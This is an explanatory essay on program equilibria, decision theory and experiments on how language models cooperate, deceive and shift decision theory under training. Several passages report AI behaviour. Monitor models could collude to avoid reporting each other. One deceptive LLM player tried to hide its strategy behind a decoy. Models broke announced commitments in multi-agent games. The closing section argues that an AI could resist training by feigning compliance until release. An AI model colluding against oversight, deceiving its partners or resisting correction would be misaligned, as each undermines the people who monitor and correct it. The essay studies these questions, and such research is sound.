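The driver in the desert could more easily rely on a hitchhiker whose code she could read, and she could bargain better still if the hitchhiker could read hers. Game theorists call this arrangement a program game. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then chooses an act on the player's behalf. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, credit the idea to 2004 work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. They add that a company's bylaws or a country's constitution could serve as the program, as long as the other side can inspect it.

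Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, one of Tennenholtz's programs compares the opponent's code with its own, character by character. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

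| The opponent submits | The copy-only program | The opponent's program | Payoffs (copy-only, opponent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 |
| A program that always defects | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| A program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 |
| A copy with one extra space | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |

If both players submit the copy-only program, which cooperates only with a copy of itself, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and she gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching programs, so two selfish players can cooperate in a game they play only once. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against one that always defects.

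A causal agent can reach the cooperative outcome without giving up CDT, because the program it picks affects what the opponent's program reads and does. In the same way, editing code at seven affects a predictor who reads it at eight.

As the last row of the table shows, two engineers who want the same thing will both lose out if one of them adds a comment or renames a variable. A temporary switch makes this weakness worse, because the agent has to store the end date somewhere. If the date is in the code, the program won't match a partner's program that has a different date or none, and both will defect even on days when both are bound to cooperate. If the date is in a separate file that the comparison ignores, the programs match, but the partner can't tell whether the agent will still be using its program when it acts.

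### Proofs instead of matching

A more robust program checks what the opponent's code will do, not how it is written. Duclaux and colleagues study DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a defector and never gets a payoff of 0.

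It is harder to see what happens when DupocBot meets itself. Each program will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to lead round in a circle. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 breaks the circle:

1. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. Anyone who reads the code can prove that *if* there is a short enough proof of C, both programs will find what they need and cooperate, so C will be true.
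3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C.
4. So a proof of C exists. If the length limit is generous enough, both programs find it and cooperate.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe an earlier program, FairBot, that relies on the same theorem. They also point out that the whole approach is limited because no general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave.

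Even when an opponent would cooperate, the proof that it will may be too long for DupocBot to find. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that defects against one particular rival and cooperates with every other program. It cooperates with DupocBot only after searching for evidence that it is facing the rival and finding none. DupocBot therefore has to prove that this search will fail, and such a proof may be longer than the search. Nobody knows whether the proof fits within DupocBot's limit on proof length. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects against a program that would have cooperated.

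An agent that plans a temporary switch therefore has good reason to keep the end condition simple. It is easy to prove things about a program that reverts at midnight on Friday, but much harder if a supervisor ends the switch whenever its own calculations favour doing so.

A program's default when it finds no proof also matters. DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled the open question of what happens when the two meet. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must choose opposite acts. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. An opponent who assumes that a commitment still holds until she can prove otherwise runs the same risk.

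### Reading the expiry date

An opponent who reads the whole program also reads the date on which it expires. Suppose two players will play ten Prisoner's Dilemmas in a row. One has adopted a DupocBot that lasts for six games, after which it will always defect. The other uses a DupocBot with no end date and can read everything. They cooperate six times and defect four times, so each earns

6 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 16

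They would have earned 20 each if the commitment had lasted throughout, and 10 each without it. Because the date is visible, the agent loses the benefit of cooperation, but only after the sixth game. Players who can see only each other's past moves usually do worse. If they know which game is last, both have a reason to defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the game before, and so on back to the first. Here the code settles the sixth game in advance, so this reasoning doesn't start.

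Suppose an opponent who can't see the date knows that the agent adopted DupocBot but thinks there is a chance *e* that it has already expired. Cooperating is worth 2 × (1 − *e*) to her. Defecting is worth 1 whether or not the program has expired, since a working DupocBot would defect too. She should therefore cooperate if *e* is below 50%.

But the agent chooses the date, which gives her reason to raise her estimate. If it can secretly bring the date forward, it will earn 3 by defecting against a trusting opponent instead of 2 by cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result that covers this case. They say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. If both players can do this, the only stable outcomes without randomising are those of the ordinary game, in which nobody reads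 any code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is enough for one player to have this freedom, because that player will defect and the other then does best to defect as well.

A hidden timer therefore hurts an honest agent as much as a dishonest one. An FDT agent might leave the date unchanged if it thought the opponent could predict how it would set the date. But to make that prediction, the opponent would need to know about the agent that submitted the program, and reading the program was supposed to make that unnecessary.

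Testing the agent from the outside is of limited help. Duclaux and colleagues observe that tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish them from real interactions, and a program with a timer can do so by checking the clock. Even a hundred honest answers in March don't show how the program will behave in April. To find out, the opponent would have to run a copy with the clock set forward, or see the part of the code that contains the timer.

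An agent can make a short commitment visible by handing a single decision to a one-time program, and the commitment would end with that decision. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) describe these as programs that run exactly once, in protected hardware, and then verifiably delete their secrets. However, Schlegel and Sun want to limit how people use information, not how long an agent follows a decision theory.

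### How much the opponent needs to see

Duclaux and colleagues measured how much of each other programs must be able to read in order to cooperate. They used eight simple programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Two programs scored 2 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the program that cooperated lost 1.

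In the first simulations, every program could read its opponent completely, and programs with above-average earnings became more common. Every sampled population ended in full cooperation, though mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

Next, they replaced the code with a partial signal about which program the opponent was. Some signals reflected how similarly two programs behaved, and others how similar their code was. At a transparency level of 0, the signal carried no information, and at a level of 1, it identified the opponent exactly. Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with.

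Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs required 80% confidence and the signals were about behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14 to cooperate with signals about behaviour, or 0.07 with signals about code. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

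The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, the payoffs and an assumption about the unsolved question of proof length, so they shouldn't be applied to real agents. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reached full cooperation at high transparency, but there was no single threshold. The suddenness of the change is still a useful warning to anyone planning a temporary switch, because hiding one more part of the program may make no difference or may end cooperation altogether.

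Cooperation between agents can be bad for other people. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems that are used to check each other's work. If each system could gain by reporting the other but both prefer mutual silence, cooperation means that neither reports anything. The researchers call this collusion and suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about each other. The designer of a trading agent may want its commitments to be easy to read, while someone who uses two copies of an agent to inspect each other may want them to be hard to read.

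### Programs that language models write

Language models are hard to use directly as players in a program game. Lin and colleagues note that a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that another agent cannot interpret, so an opponent would learn little from seeing them. But a model can write an ordinary program to act for it, which the opponent can read.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They took 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate ten times in a row with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' descriptive titles and comments were removed, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was scrambled. Models have improved since,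 but a model with a 16% error rate is a poor substitute for a proof.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each contest had ten rounds, and in each round both sides wrote a new program and the two programs played ten moves. The model could see the opponent's program from the previous round while writing, and its program could read the opponent's current code while running. Some players had instructions only to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to use deception where it helped. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gains a point for any coin it collects, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is in the opponent's colour.

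The cooperative players resisted exploitation fairly well. They earned less against the other two types than against each other, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation as moderate. The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative players often wrote defences against what the opponent had done in the previous round.

One deceptive player in the Coin Game planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It told its programmer (the same model, in a second step) to hide this behind a decoy function and never to mention "simulation" in the code. The finished program contained no decoy. Its bland names may fool a hurried reader, but anyone who followed the main loop could see it predicting the opponent's move.

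The experiment provides less support for code-based commitments than these results might suggest. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and increasingly copied the opponent's last move. Reading code is less useful when a program can punish a defection on the next move, which is impossible in a one-shot game. Cooperation also didn't always last when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which higher-scoring types spread. Plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, and both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

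They also asked a different model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar opponents, because requiring an exact copy is fragile. In ten pairings of independently written programs, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After a move on which both had cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But these programs played only each other, so the result doesn't show whether a defector could get them to cooperate by imitating their style.

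Each program in the main experiment lasted for one round, and both sides knew it. Players still prepared for the next round by studying the opponent's expired program. From the second round on, only 9.9% of new programs showed no sign of reacting to the opponent's previous one. Preparing this way is reasonable against an opponent who changes slowly, but against one who changes quickly it leaves a player as exposed as the blackmailer who relies on Monday's copy.

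### Announcements that language models break

Most agents will say what they intend to do instead of exchanging programs. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether three leading models of early 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick) do what they say they will do. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an intended action to the group, and then chose an action in secret. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty, but the others saw afterward what had happened and could trust the agent less in later rounds.

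When all five agents were the same model, the share of announcements they broke varied enormously from game to game:

| Model | Fewest broken | Most broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 10% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. An agent that expects the others to make the maximum effort does best by doing the same, so it gains nothing by breaking a promise to do so. Claude's perfect record in this game is therefore little evidence of whether it would keep a promise when breaking it would bring a higher reward.

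When agents broke an announcement, they had usually planned to. In the games with the most deception, their private plans already included more than 90% of these breaks. Across all 18 combinations of model and game, the figure was about 79%. The main exception was GPT-5.2, which had planned only 4.5% of its breaks in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

An opponent who could read the plans would have had a great advantage. By the same figures, agents broke their announcements about 90% of the time when the plan contradicted the announcement, and about 17% when the plan matched it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plans may not reveal what drives a model's choice. The experimenters also showed each agent its plan again just before it acted, which may have encouraged the agent to follow it.

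### Who loses when models read announcements differently

The largest harm to one side came in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to a diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Ordering the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to her share of the bill, so each diner does better by ordering it. But if everyone does, each gains $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.

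Shi and colleagues placed a single Llama agent among four agents of another model:

| The other four agents | When Llama announced | Llama's average | The others' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | First | $0.82 | $2.37 | $1.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | Last | $0.23 | $2.68 | $2.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First | $0.02 | $2.62 | $2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Last | −$0.10 | $2.67 | $2.77 |

The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Everyone pays the same share, so the payoffs show what the agents ordered. When Llama announced first, the others ordered the expensive dish almost every time. Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude.

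Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments to coordinate around, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. This would explain why Llama did even worse when it spoke last and had heard more promises. But it doesn't explain all the results. Groups made up entirely of Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, breaking 98.4% of their announcements and earning $2.99 each. When two Llamas played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llamas earned $2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. The payoffs imply that GPT-5.2 ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time in those games. The models respond to announcements differently, but nobody has yet described the difference well enough to predict which model will lose.

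In mixed groups, Claude and GPT-5.2 earned the same amount. In the first round, both usually promised the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they were honestly announcing the expensive dish, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. They still earned $2 each because, although their announcements had become believable, they were announcing that they would not cooperate. To reach $3, each would have needed to make a believable promise to order the cheap dish if the others did too.

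An agent that merely announces a temporary switch to a more trustworthy decision theory should expect little benefit, because an agent that had not switched could make the same announcement just as easily. Opponents also can't safely judge an agent by its honesty in a different game.

These experiments do not show which decision theory the models followed. A causal agent would order the expensive dish whatever the others did. An FDT agent that knew it was dining with four copies of itself might order the cheap one, because the copies would do the same. The all-Llama groups behaved as such FDT agents might, but the experimenters did not tell the models that they were playing with copies, and a simple preference for the cheap dish would lead to the same orders.

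None of the experiments had an agent adopt a different decision theory for a limited period. An experimenter could assign one agent a new rule for, say, four of the ten rounds, and tell only some of its opponents when the rule would end. Comparing the agent's earnings against the two groups, during and after those rounds, would show how much knowing this mattered. But the experimenter would first need a reliable way to change how a model reasons about such choices and to check that the change had worked.

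## A language model whose decision theory was shifted by training

Researchers have changed which decision theory a language model favours, though they did not aim to make the change temporary. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* described an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning as it played Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. When asked after training which decision theory is correct, the model named causal decision theory (CDT) 3.4 times as often as before.

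### Why the grading rewards defection

In each game, two copies of the model choose at the same time. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. With these payoffs, a copy that cooperates lowers its own score by one point and raises the other's by two. Some prompts raised the lone defector's payoff from 2 to 10.

The prompts presented this as short stories. In one, two vendors at a one-day fair must each decide, before the gates open, whether to post the standard price or slash it. According to the prompt, the other vendor is another instance of the same model, reading the same sheet. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the puzzle. In one answer from the start of training, it goes back and forth at length between the causal argument for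 slashing the price and the thought that an identical vendor will make the same choice, and finally keeps the standard price.

The experimenters collected 16 answers to each prompt and graded each answer by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. The training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those that scored below it less likely. A group of four answers, three of which cooperate, shows the effect:

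| Answer | Points against the other three | Grade | Compared with the group's average of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three that cooperate | 1, 1, −1 | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| The one that defects | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | +1.25 |

Training on this group makes defection more likely. The same happens in any mixed group, because with these payoffs a defector's grade in a group of *n* answers is always higher than a cooperator's by

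(*n* + 1) / (*n* − 1)

points, which is 1.67 in a group of four and 1.13 in a group of 16. If all the answers agree, every grade equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The training therefore treats a group that cooperates and earns 1 point each exactly like a group that defects and earns nothing.

Kimi's average score fell during training, and one commenter took this as proof that the training method was broken. The experimenters replied that the method was improving the model against a fixed opponent, as such methods normally do. Against any given opponent, a defector earns one point more than a cooperator. But here the model plays copies of itself, so its average score equals the proportion of games in which it cooperates. If that proportion falls from 90% to zero, the average falls from 0.9 points to zero.

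All 16 answers face nearly the same opponents, so the grading in effect compares what different choices earn in the same circumstances. Casper had predicted that this kind of learning would lead to CDT. The experimenters also cite a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues about programs that learn the value of each action from experience. If such a program explores enough, and its reward depends on its general tendencies as well as on its action, it can settle only into behaviour that CDT recommends.

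A commenter shows how this works in Newcomb's problem. Let *p* be the probability that the current model takes one box. Suppose the reward for an answer is 10*p*, minus 1 if that answer takes one box. Every answer in a group comes from the same model, so *p* is the same for all of them, and those that take both boxes earn 1 point more. Training therefore favours taking both boxes, which lowers *p* and reduces the reward for every answer.

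Training would have had the opposite effect if each copy had received the pair's combined score. Each copy would then get 2 if both cooperated, 1 if only one did and 0 if neither did, so cooperating would always raise its reward. The experimenters think AI companies probably use shared rewards like this when they train agents to work together.

### What changed

The experimenters trained a rank-32 adapter, a small set of extra weights added to Kimi's own, and left the original weights unchanged. Training took 70 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, for a total of 35,840 answers.

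The figure of 3.4 comes from asking Kimi 1,000 times for its favourite decision theory. When Kimi didn't name CDT, it mostly named FDT or updateless decision theory, and seldom EDT. The more capable models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100.

A team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research created the second measure, DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). Epoch AI, which tracks the abilities of AI models, describes it as 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, most of them written by Oesterheld. The 407 capability questions have correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. The other 130 are attitude questions, such as whether the model recommends taking one box, and have no correct answers.

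The best models answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right. Kimi got just under 90% after its training, and the experimenters found at most a tiny decline from its score before training. Kimi therefore appears to understand the theories about as well as it did, but to favour a different one.

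On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. One more moved from agreeing with neither to agreeing with CDT. On net, about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT switched to CDT.

| Subject of the question | Moved to CDT only | Moved to EDT only |
|---|---|---|
| Several parties | 8 | 0 |
| A predictor | 7 | 0 |
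| A Prisoner's Dilemma against copies | 3 | 0 |
| A stag hunt, where a joint effort pays best but fails if one side drops out | 3 | 0 |
| Abstract questions | 3 | 2 |

The experimenters conclude that training in these games made Kimi more sympathetic to CDT even on abstract questions. The benchmark offers little evidence for the claim about abstract questions, since three answers moved one way and two the other. Better evidence comes from the 1,000 answers about Kimi's favourite theory, where the effect is too large to be chance. The benchmark also shows that the change spread from games against copies to problems about predictors, which never appeared in training.

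Many of the 24 changes may also be less firm than they look. The experimenters repeated one attitude question about a thousand times before and after training. The question mentions a survey in which users of LessWrong, an internet forum where FDT is popular, overwhelmingly favoured one-boxing, and asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Kimi chose CDT 11.8% of the time before training and 25.4% afterwards. It still usually chose EDT, and the benchmark count recorded no change on this question. A single answer can hide a shift of this size, or make a modest shift look like a reversal.

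### What the attitude questions leave out

The benchmark labels answers "EDT" or "CDT", with no category for FDT. EDT and FDT agree on most of its questions, so a move away from "EDT only" might equally be a move away from FDT. A commenter asked why it didn't include Parfit's hitchhiker, where FDT recommends paying the driver and EDT does not. One of its creators answered that they had limited its scope at the start and would like to add such cases. Without them, the benchmark cannot show whether a model would keep its promise to pay the driver after being rescued.

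Answers to some of the questions also depend on more than views on decision theory. In one question, discussed in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a programmer called Alice asks her assistant whether it has any concerns about whether her program will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Asked four times whether the assistant must warn her, Claude Opus 4.7 said no each time. This counts as the CDT answer, but it also depends on what an assistant is obliged to mention. Cooper found 16 such questions among those where Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT, and thinks they probably make its EDT score too low. This matters less for Kimi, because the experimenters compared its answers to the same questions before and after training.

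Oesterheld and others found that more capable commercial models tend to lean more towards EDT, and Anthropic confirmed the pattern when it tested Opus 4.7. This appears to conflict with the theory that reinforcement learning encourages CDT. A contributor who had worked on the benchmark suggested as an explanation that AI companies do not yet do much training in which a model's reward depends on what its copies do. Another suspected that the companies' training methods push models towards FDT, perhaps by accident. Neither had evidence from inside the companies.

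### How far the experiment reaches

The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple setting and several details that made the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies will train commercial models on games that mirror the Prisoner's Dilemma so directly. More ordinary training with several agents might push models towards CDT in a similar way. The push would probably be weaker and less consistent, but companies may run far more than 70 steps of such training. The experimenters have no good estimate of the overall effect, and they say a company could perhaps cancel it easily by training its model to hold the views the company wants.

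They propose that one team try to produce the shift under more realistic conditions while another tries to prevent it. The second team could, for example, test inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts openly ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it in other settings.

It is also uncertain what the model learned, because defecting against a copy is not always a sign of CDT. Kimi's answers are partly random, so two copies can answer the same prompt differently. If the model knew that it cooperates exactly 70% of the time, its own choice would tell it nothing new about its copy, and even an EDT agent would defect. Suppose instead that it thinks every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Cooperating then raises its estimate that the copy cooperates to two thirds, and defecting lowers it to one third. By EDT's formula, the two choices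 are worth

Cooperate: 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3

Defect: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

The EDT agent defects here too. With these payoffs, it cooperates only if doing so raises its copy's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. A commenter who generally prefers FDT thought that FDT probably also recommends defecting in this training.

Kimi could therefore have learned to defect without adopting CDT. It also began naming CDT as the correct theory, which counts against that reading, but the same commenter pointed out that people who write about these puzzles usually associate defection with CDT. A model trained to defect might therefore also start calling CDT correct.

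### What models say and how they play

A model may not act on the decision theory it claims to favor. One commenter doubted that models have a single decision theory to report. He argued that a model can play many characters and tends to give the answers people seem to want. In his view, people who bring up FDT are usually enthusiasts, so the model expresses approval of it.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test from early 2026 that shows how hard such statements can be to interpret. Seven leading models all said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then asked what they would do if the opaque box could hold only $1,001, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of Kimi, switched to taking both. The tester suggests that models that switch weren't reasoning from principle. But DeepSeek's calculation is the one an evidential agent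 would make. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the averages are

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

EDT and FDT both recommend taking both boxes here. They would recommend taking one box only if the predictor were right more than about 99.95% of the time. Grok 4 got the same averages but took one box, which none of the three theories supports. An observer who used one-boxing to identify evidential or functional agents would have misclassified both models.

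In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player received 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the other player 0. The researchers told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, varying the figure from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten answers at each level.

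| Model | Similarity not mentioned | As the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Defects | Switches abruptly to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects | Defects at every level, including 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates most (70% of the time) at a similarity of 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixes the two | Cooperates slightly more |

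The other five models behaved roughly as Kimi did, though some switched more gradually. A simple calculation shows why an agent might switch. Suppose the stated similarity *b* is the probability that the other player will cooperate if the agent does, and that the other player otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *b* exceeds 50%. The models that switched cooperated every time only when *b* was somewhat higher than that.

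Their written reasoning mostly fits their choices. As the stated similarity rose, more of them argued that similar reasoners will reach the same decision, and hardly any appealed to the good of both players. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not affect, which is the argument causal decision theorists make.

But a further test casts doubt on whether the models cooperated because they understood how their choices were connected. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models, not including Kimi, where the similarity score supposedly came from, which in some cases was a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls. Two agents whose coins landed the same way have learned nothing about each other's decisions, so no decision theory gives them a reason to cooperate. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised such scores as noise,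 and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Some of the cooperation may therefore be a response to the word "similar", which an opponent could exploit by falsely claiming to be similar.

Before its training, Kimi K2.6 was fairly consistent in that it seldom named CDT as its favourite theory and cooperated with an agent it believed to be exactly like itself. No one has reported testing whether the trained version cooperates at different levels of similarity. If it still cooperated at 100% similarity, the training would have changed mainly its answers about decision theory and its play in the 32 stories. If it defected at every level of similarity, as GPT 5.4 mini does, the change would extend to a game with different wording and payoffs, and an opponent would have good reason to treat it as a CDT agent.

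### Could the shift be temporary?

An adapter makes reversion easy to carry out. If W is one of the model's original tables of weights, the model with the adapter uses

W + BA

where B and A are two much narrower tables and only B and A change during training. "Rank 32" means that B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. For an illustrative table of 7,000 by 7,000, this means training 448,000 numbers instead of 49 million. As long as the designers keep BA separate, they can stop adding it and the model is exactly what it was before. They can also put it back later, so in principle they could have the model favour CDT on weekdays only.

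The designers would then end the window from outside, as the drug does for Parfit's robbery victim, regardless of the model's opinion of the change. Removing the adapter would be less clean if they had merged it into W and then trained the model further, because the later training would have built on the shifted version. Agreements and copies made during the window would remain, as with any temporary switch.

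No published experiment seems to have tested whether such a shift can be reversed. The Kimi experimenters report the model before and after training, and leave methods of counteracting the shift to future work. An informative test would keep the adapter in place and train it on the pair's combined score until Kimi cooperated again. Unloading the adapter would reveal little, because the original weights never changed. After retraining, Kimi's stated views might return to what they were before, or it might cooperate while still calling CDT correct. Repeating the cycle would show whether each switch took fewer training steps than the last.

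A prompt would be an even easier way to switch decision theories, since it needs no training and its effect ends with the conversation. Models can state what the theories recommend. A commenter on *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* asked GPT-4o whether it would take one box if it used CDT, and it answered no. This was one question to one model, and it tested only whether the model could apply a theory it had been given. There seems to be no published test in which researchers told a model to adopt a decision theory for part of a session, had it play against predictors or copies, withdrew the instruction, and checked whether its choices returned to normal.

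In a partial parallel from moral reasoning, The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that instructions at the start of a conversation can make models more inclined to follow moral rules or to weigh consequences. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted most in the test, and it also refused more requests whichever morality the instructions favoured. A prompt meant to change only a model's decision theory might also have side effects, and a test would need to look for them.

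The Kimi experiment contains an accidental hint that a question's wording can undo the effect of training. Before training, Kimi never said in 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational. Afterwards it said so in 18 of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no every time, both before and after training. In its written reasoning, it comes to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational. The training had evidently not erased the case for cooperation, and naming a community that favours cooperation was enough to bring it back. The effect was incomplete, since Kimi's support for CDT still doubled on the survey question, which also names LessWrong.

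This is encouraging for someone who wants to reverse a shift easily, but it is worrying for someone who relies on the shift. Suppose a company loads the adapter so that copies of a model won't collude when they check each other's work. The precaution would be weak if one copy could restore the habit of cooperating by mentioning a website.

### Would an agent resist the change?

Some researchers worry that an AI could protect its goals from training. If it wants something that it can get only after training is over, and knows that training will change what it wants, it has a reason to behave as its trainers hope until they release it. An argument from 2025 extends this worry to decision theories. It has two premises:

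1. The AI has a goal that reaches beyond the current round of training, and it already follows some decision theory.
2. It knows that training will change that theory, and judges by its present theory that the change would make it worse at achieving the goal.

The AI then has a reason to resist the training so that it keeps its decision theory until its release, even if the training would not change its goal. This conclusion also depends on the AI knowing how to influence what training does to it.

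The argument matters because an AI with the right goals could still do harm with the wrong decision theory. It might give away resources in pointless deals with distant agents it can never contact, or turn down valuable ones. Resistance would also make the result of training harder to predict, since a method that should produce one theory might leave another in place. According to the argument, this resistance would probably appear later than resistance to changes of goals, because it takes more sophisticated reasoning. That makes it less likely to arise, but a more capable AI would also be better at hiding it.

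The author's first illustration was that a causal agent does not want to become an evidential one, or the reverse. A commenter objected that causal agents very often do want to change, because a predictor who examines them after the change will reward them for it. He added that the objection does not defeat the argument, because the second premise already requires the agent to expect the change to do harm.

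The objection narrows the argument. A causal agent being trained to take one box should resist only if the training also applies to predictors who have already examined it, much as the trading program would pay $49 million to keep out a patch against retro blackmail. An agent that follows FDT has a more general reason to resist being turned into a causal agent if it expects to meet predictors, but not if it expects only ordinary tasks.

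Before training, Kimi mostly favoured theories like FDT, and the training pushed it towards CDT, which raises the question of whether it resisted. It could have done so by always cooperating, because a group in which all 16 answers cooperate doesn't change the model. But even if it cooperated 99% of the time, about 15% of the groups would still contain a defection for the training to reward. The experimenters also chose prompts on which Kimi's initial rate of cooperation varied, so there was usually a defection to reward.

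Kimi's views did shift, and the experimenters report no sign of resistance. This is weak evidence for or against the argument, because the experiment met neither of its premises. Nothing in the stories about vendors indicated that Kimi's answers would change its decision theory, and nobody gave Kimi a long-term goal that the change would have damaged.

A proper test would give a model such a goal and tell it truthfully how the training would alter its choices. One version of the training would teach it to take one box only if the predictor examines it after the training, and another would teach it to take one box regardless of when she examined it. If the model reasons causally and guards its decision theory, it should accept the first and resist the second. If it resists both equally, it may just dislike being changed, and if it resists neither, it either lacks the motive or does not know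 how to resist. Researchers could measure resistance by comparing the model's answers when it believes they will count towards training with those it gives when it believes they won't, and by recording how many training steps each version takes. Running the test on models of different abilities would show whether only the more capable ones resist.

The same test could be used for reversion, which is also a change of decision theory. A model that had followed causal decision theory for a period might accept training to one-box with future predictors, yet resist a full return to FDT. Its designers would then have a version of son-of-CDT that resembled the original model in most conversations. The difference would show only in its answers to questions about predictors who had studied it before the retraining.
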